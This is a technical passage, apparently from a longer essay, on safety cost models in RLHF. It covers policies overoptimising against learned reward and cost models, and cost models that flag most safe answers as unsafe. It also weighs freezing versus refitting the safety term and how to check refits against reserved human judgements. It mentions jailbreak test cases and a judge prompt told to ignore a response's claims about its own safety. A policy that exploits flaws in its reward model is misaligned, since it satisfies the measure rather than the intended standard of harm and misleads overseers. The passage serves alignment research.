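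A refreshed model may also come too late. When Wolf and colleagues continued training a policy that had already overoptimised, new reward models often failed to repair it. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was more reliable. If a robot has spent months learning to cross playgrounds, the designer may need to replace both the cost model and the policy.

### Mistakes that were there from the start

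A cost model can be wrong about familiar responses as well as new ones. Pandit and colleagues argue that the Safe RLHF cost model can give a safe answer a cost above zero merely because annotators ranked it against even safer ones. They also argue that the model reacts to alarming words rather than to a response's meaning.

Their argument about ranking rests on a small example. Hold the cost of a very safe answer at −0.9, and let $C$ be the cost of another answer that annotators also labelled safe but ranked as more harmful. If $N$ comparisons pull $C$ up and $K$ safety labels pull it down, the best value satisfies

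$$K\,\sigma(C) \;=\; \frac{N}{1+e^{\,C+0.9}}$$

Five responses form ten pairs, so Pandit and colleagues set $N/K = 2$. The solution is then about 0.12, which marks a safe answer as unsafe. They add that the imbalance worsens with more responses, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of labels.

However, the example differs from Dai and colleagues' loss, in which every comparison comes with labels for both responses, so $N$ and $K$ grow together. With $N = K$, the solution is $C = -0.45$, halfway between the safest answer's cost and zero, no matter how many comparisons are added. The example also holds the safest answer's cost fixed. If training could lower that cost too, it could satisfy the ranking while keeping both costs below zero.

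The measurements are a better reason for concern. On 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF test data, Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Their own cost model, trained on the same data with safety labels alone, made 30 errors in total. They also tested on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. Human judges accepted the Safe RLHF policy's responses to 400 of the 450 prompts, while the new cost model accepted 412 and the Safe RLHF cost model accepted only 32.

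These figures imply an accuracy of 57.8% on the Safe RLHF test data, whereas Dai and colleagues reported between 84.5% and 95.6% for their three rounds. A misplaced boundary between safe and unsafe could explain much of the difference. A model that ranks responses well but scores them all too high would flag nearly everything as unsafe.

Pandit and colleagues' examples fit this explanation. The Safe RLHF model gave a score of 0.80 to a reply that said to call a locksmith, and 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical. Both replies were safe. Among the four jailbreak cases listed with both models' scores, the only unsafe response had the highest score, 0.84, so a border at 0.82 would have classified all four correctly. Four cases are weak evidence, but a designer who suspects a misplaced border can test this by moving the border before replacing the model.

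False alarms on safe answers can defeat a safety term completely. If the cost model wrongly gave the robot's safe route a cost of 1, both routes would get the same penalty. The safe route would score 1 and the shortcut 5, so the robot would take the shortcut. A multiplier would keep rising because the average cost never fell, but it would lower both scores equally, so the robot would still take the shortcut. A hard constraint would leave no permitted route.

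Better cost models make policies safer. Pandit and colleagues tested each cost model with each objective, and the new cost model helped under both objectives, according to human judges and WildGuard, a safety classifier from another team.

They acknowledge that their cost model has limits too. It learned from only 2,500 examples, treats harm as all or nothing, and may miss new kinds of jailbreaks. Freezing the model would preserve those limits.

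A judge from outside the training process matters because cost models also serve as evaluators. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses the Safe RLHF loss to train the model that measures its results. If the training and evaluation models share a fault, the evaluation will not reveal it.

### Should the safety term stay frozen at all?

The case for freezing is that a standard can weaken if it is allowed to change. Suppose the people who label the robot's trips gradually get used to the crowded square, so each refit gives the shortcut a lower cost. With a weight of 5, the robot switches to the shortcut once the shortcut's cost falls below 0.8. The weight would still be 5, and nobody would have decided to accept more danger. Commercial pressure could move the labels in the same direction. With a frozen cost model, the designer can at least compare this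 year's policy with last year's on the same scale.

A frozen cost model continues to miss the playground and raise the false alarms. Freezing preserves its scores, but the designer wanted to preserve a judgement about harm, and the old scores reflect that judgement less reliably the longer the policy trains. A fixed cost model is therefore a poor choice while the policy is still changing. Refitting the model without restrictions is not much better, because the designer can then no longer compare the old and new standards.

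A designer can instead refit the cost model while freezing the written criteria for harm, the cost limit, and a set of human judgements that is never used for training. The model then learns about playgrounds from new comparisons, while what counts as dangerous stays the same.

Written criteria can be used directly to score responses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) asks a judge model whether a response contains content that meaningfully helps cause harm, and uses the probability the judge gives to "true" as the score. The question includes an instruction to ignore any claims the response makes about its own safety. Anyone can read the question and check that it has not changed. But a new judge model may interpret the same words differently, so keeping the safety term frozen requires fixed examples as well as fixed wording.

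The reserved judgements supply those examples. Before using a refitted cost model, the designer checks that it still agrees with them. If it now scores the crowded square as harmless, the refit has weakened the standard, even if it fits the new data well. The designer can also use these judgements to keep the model's zero point in place, which a fixed cost limit requires.

The set of reserved harmful responses has to be large enough to reveal a change. Suppose the old cost model misses 2% of harmful responses and the new one misses 5%. With 50 reserved responses, we would expect 1 miss from the old model and 2.5 from the new one, an order that chance could easily reverse. With 500, we would expect 10 and 25, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

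However, old judgements can't be used to detect ageing, because they cover only old responses. A cost model could agree with all of them and still miss the playground. The designer also needs people to label fresh responses from the current policy, using the same criteria. Dai and colleagues did something close to this. Their evaluation set included prompts written for their 14 categories of harm and 10% of the prompts from each round of attacks on the model, and crowdworkers labelled the new responses.

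Another option is to keep the old cost model alongside the new one and use whichever cost is higher. The new model could then add to the dangers the old one flags but not remove any, so the old false alarms would remain. Wolf and colleagues tried the equivalent for rewards, taking the lowest score given by any round's reward model. With their smaller reward models, this did not match refitting on all the data collected so far, but with larger ones it came close by the fourth round.

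The meaning of a frozen safety term can also shift if its inputs are features from inside a network that is still learning, even though the term's own parameters stay the same. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) avoids this problem for a different part of the reward by taking the features from a frozen copy of the network.

Reserved judgements also become a less reliable test if designers use them too often. Suppose a team refits the cost model 20 times, tests each version on 500 reserved judgements, and keeps the best. If every version is really 90% accurate and their errors are independent, the best will typically score about 92.5% by luck alone. Selecting it fits the cost model to the reserved set, even though nobody trained on that set. The team can avoid this by choosing between versions on one set of judgements and saving another for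 a single final test.
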